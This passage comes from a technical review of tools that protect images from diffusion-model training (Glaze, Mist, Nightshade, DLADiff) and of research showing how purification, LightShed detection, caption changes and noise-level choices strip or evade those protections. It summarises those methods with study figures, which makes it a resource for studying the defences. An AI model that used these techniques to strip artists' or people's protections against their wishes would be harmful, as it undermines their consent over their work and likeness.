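Hönig and colleagues also report that choosing the best of the four purification methods for each picture gave results at least as good as unprotected training. That comparison favors purification, which gets four attempts while unprotected training gets one. The judges were paid online workers, because most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. Protection varied a lot between artists, and some kept much more of it than the median.

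Hönig and colleagues told the tools' developers about their findings before publishing. Glaze's team responded with version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues say protects against the specific methods in the study. They had found that Glaze 2.0 and a similar update to Mist did not. But an update can't protect pictures already online, and future trainers can look for ways around the new version.

Newer image models make purification easier still. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, used general-purpose models, including FLUX.1 and GPT-4o, without adapting them to any protection. They tested six protection schemes in eight case studies, some on watermarks and face editing. In one, they fine-tuned a model on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. An automatic classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of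 the resulting pictures. This rose to 74.6% after regeneration with FLUX.1, and to 48.2% with INSIGHT, a dedicated purification method. But even after regeneration, Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for only 4.1% of the pictures, so the style may not have fully returned.

Pleimling and colleagues then included the image model in the optimisation to try to make protections that withstand regeneration. In a scheme against face editing, only 17% of the protected images withstood regeneration, and the optimisation stopped improving after a few rounds. PDM shows that this approach can work against blurring and compression. Park and colleagues suggest including generative purifiers in PDM's training as well, but leave open whether the result would survive regeneration.

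### Learning to recognise a protection tool

A trainer can also learn what a particular tool's perturbations look like. Protection tools are public, so anyone can run one on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) train a network on such examples to find the perturbation in a new picture and remove it. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), this works because the perturbations are more regular than the pictures they are added to.

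LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. Detection is enough to defeat Nightshade, because its poisons must enter the training set to do any harm. If a large group of artists published the 12,000 poisons that the word "dog" might require, about two would get through at that rate. A trainer who discarded the flagged pictures would be doing what an artist wanted if the artist only wanted to be left out of training. But Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed can also clean the pictures, which would let the trainer keep them.

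Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist's protection. They protected photographs of cats with Mist, ran LightShed or other purification methods on them, and used textual inversion to train a new word for each group of five photographs. In more than 85% of comparisons, judges preferred pictures generated from the clean photographs to those generated from LightShed's output. However, the judges showed no significant preference between the clean results and those from unpurified Mist-protected photographs, so the study, which had 15 participants, could barely detect the protection LightShed was meant to remove. LightShed's processing may have caused some of the damage.

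The LightShed researchers say in a University of Cambridge article that they want to prompt better protection tools, not to attack existing ones. Co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi calls the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses".

### Changing the training procedure

Two other studies changed how the model trains as well as the pictures it trains on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), three of whom helped develop MetaCloak, argue in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* that perturbations work by offering the model a shortcut. The model ties DreamBooth's rare word to the perturbation's fine pattern because the pattern is easier to learn than the person's face. As evidence, they show that CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a common space, puts perturbed portraits further from descriptions of a person and closer to descriptions of noise.

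To break the link, they restore the photographs with existing image-restoration models and then add separate words for the noise to the training captions. They tested seven protections on four people, scoring identity and picture quality from −1 to 1. For photographs protected with Anti-DreamBooth's main method, the procedure raised identity from −0.67 to 0.09 and quality from −0.52 to 0.62. For MetaCloak, it raised identity from −0.35 to 0.38 and quality from −0.53 to 0.58. Clean photographs put through the same procedure scored 0.14 for identity and 0.54 for quality, so little or no protection remained on these measures.

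The identity scores are noisy because they cover only four people. Ordinary training on clean photographs scored −0.13, lower than training on protected photographs after this treatment. The new words need to be chosen carefully, as some that Liu and colleagues tried gave very poor results. Restoration on its own was vulnerable to a perturber who knew about it. When Liu and colleagues designed new perturbations against the restoration models, with a budget of 16/255, the average of the two scores fell from 0.29 to −0.01. When the captions were changed as well, the average started lower, at 0.10, but fell only to 0.08.

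Styborski, Lyu and colleagues found in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (ICCV 2025) that protective perturbations act mainly at low to middle noise levels. When a picture is nearly all noise, predicting the noise is easy, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero whatever the perturber does. When a picture has almost no noise, the network cannot detect it and predicts roughly zero every time, which also leaves little gradient to follow. A trainer who avoids low to middle noise levels therefore avoids much of the perturbation's effect.

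Styborski and colleagues tested avoiding the lower noise levels when training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images with six kinds of perturbation, including versions of AdvDM, SDS and PhotoGuard. Generated pictures of an object had an average similarity to the original photographs of 0.46 after ordinary training on clean data and 0.21 after ordinary training on perturbed data. Avoiding the lower noise levels helped a lot against perturbations that raise the loss but little against encoder attacks, and it raised the average across all six only to 0.22. JPEG compression alone raised the average to 0.37. Combining both methods with a mask that limits learning to the object itself returned similarity to 0.46.

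Differentiating through the training run would not solve this problem by itself, because the gradient would be exact for a trainer who uses every noise level, and the actual trainer might skip some. A perturber could average over several training procedures, as MetaPoison averages over several networks, but would have to guess those procedures before publishing the photographs.

### Newer generators

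The perturber also has to guess which model the trainer will use. Park and colleagues made perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned two later models on the protected faces of ten people. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, most of the protection remained. PDM's face score was 0.076 and PhotoGuard's was 0.191, compared with 0.454 for unprotected photographs.

SDXL, from 2023, differs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its encoder and text encoders, and its main network is larger. Unprotected photographs scored 0.662 on SDXL, and those protected with PhotoGuard, ACE, Anti-DreamBooth, AdvDM or CAAT scored between 0.685 and 0.701, so these older methods gave no protection. PDM did have an effect, reducing the score to 0.461, but this is still slightly higher than the 0.406 that unprotected photographs scored on Stable Diffusion 1.5. SDXL therefore learned a face protected with PDM about as well as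 the older model learned an unprotected one.

Encoder attacks transfer especially poorly to models with a different encoder, because that encoder computes a different latent. Park and colleagues suggest training PDM on several models with different designs, which is practical because PDM needs training only once. They leave open whether this would help with generators newer than SDXL.

### Copying a face without fine-tuning

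Some newer tools copy a face from a single photograph without fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues tested two of them, IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID. Both pass the photograph through a face-recognition network, which encodes the person's identity as a list of numbers, and extra layers in the image generator use those numbers to draw the face. No weights change, so $\partial\theta^*/\partial\delta$ is zero and the right protection is an ordinary adversarial example, as it was for PhotoGuard.

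Earlier protections do little against tools such as FaceID and InstantID because they don't target the face-recognition network these tools use. Jia and colleagues protected CelebA-HQ photographs with Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and two similar methods, but the network's similarity score between the protected and original photographs was still at least 0.95 for each method. Pictures generated from the protected photographs still resembled the real person, with similarity scores of about 0.41 for FaceID and 0.61 for InstantID.

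DLADiff therefore adds two perturbations to each photograph. The first, with a budget of 7/255, targets fine-tuning and alternates between updating the pixels and training a surrogate, much as Anti-DreamBooth does. The second uses PGD to make the face look like a different person to several face-recognition networks at once:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i \cos\!\big(F_i(x'+\delta),\, F_i(x)\big)$$

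Here $x'$ is the photograph with the first perturbation added, $x$ is the original, and $F_i$ is the list of numbers from the $i$-th network. The perturbation against fine-tuning comes first because optimising it afterwards could erase the changes that fool the face-recognition networks.

With a budget of 11/255 for this second layer, similarity to the real person fell to 0.039 for FaceID and 0.049 for InstantID. Against DreamBooth, the first layer reduced similarity on CelebA-HQ from 0.580 to 0.096 with the prompt used to optimise it, but only from 0.364 to 0.264 with another prompt. Together, the two layers can change a pixel on the face by up to 18 levels. The paper's robustness tests cover only the first layer, which protects against fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the second would survive compression or regeneration. The second layer also relies on the tool using a face-recognition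 network similar to those the perturber attacked.
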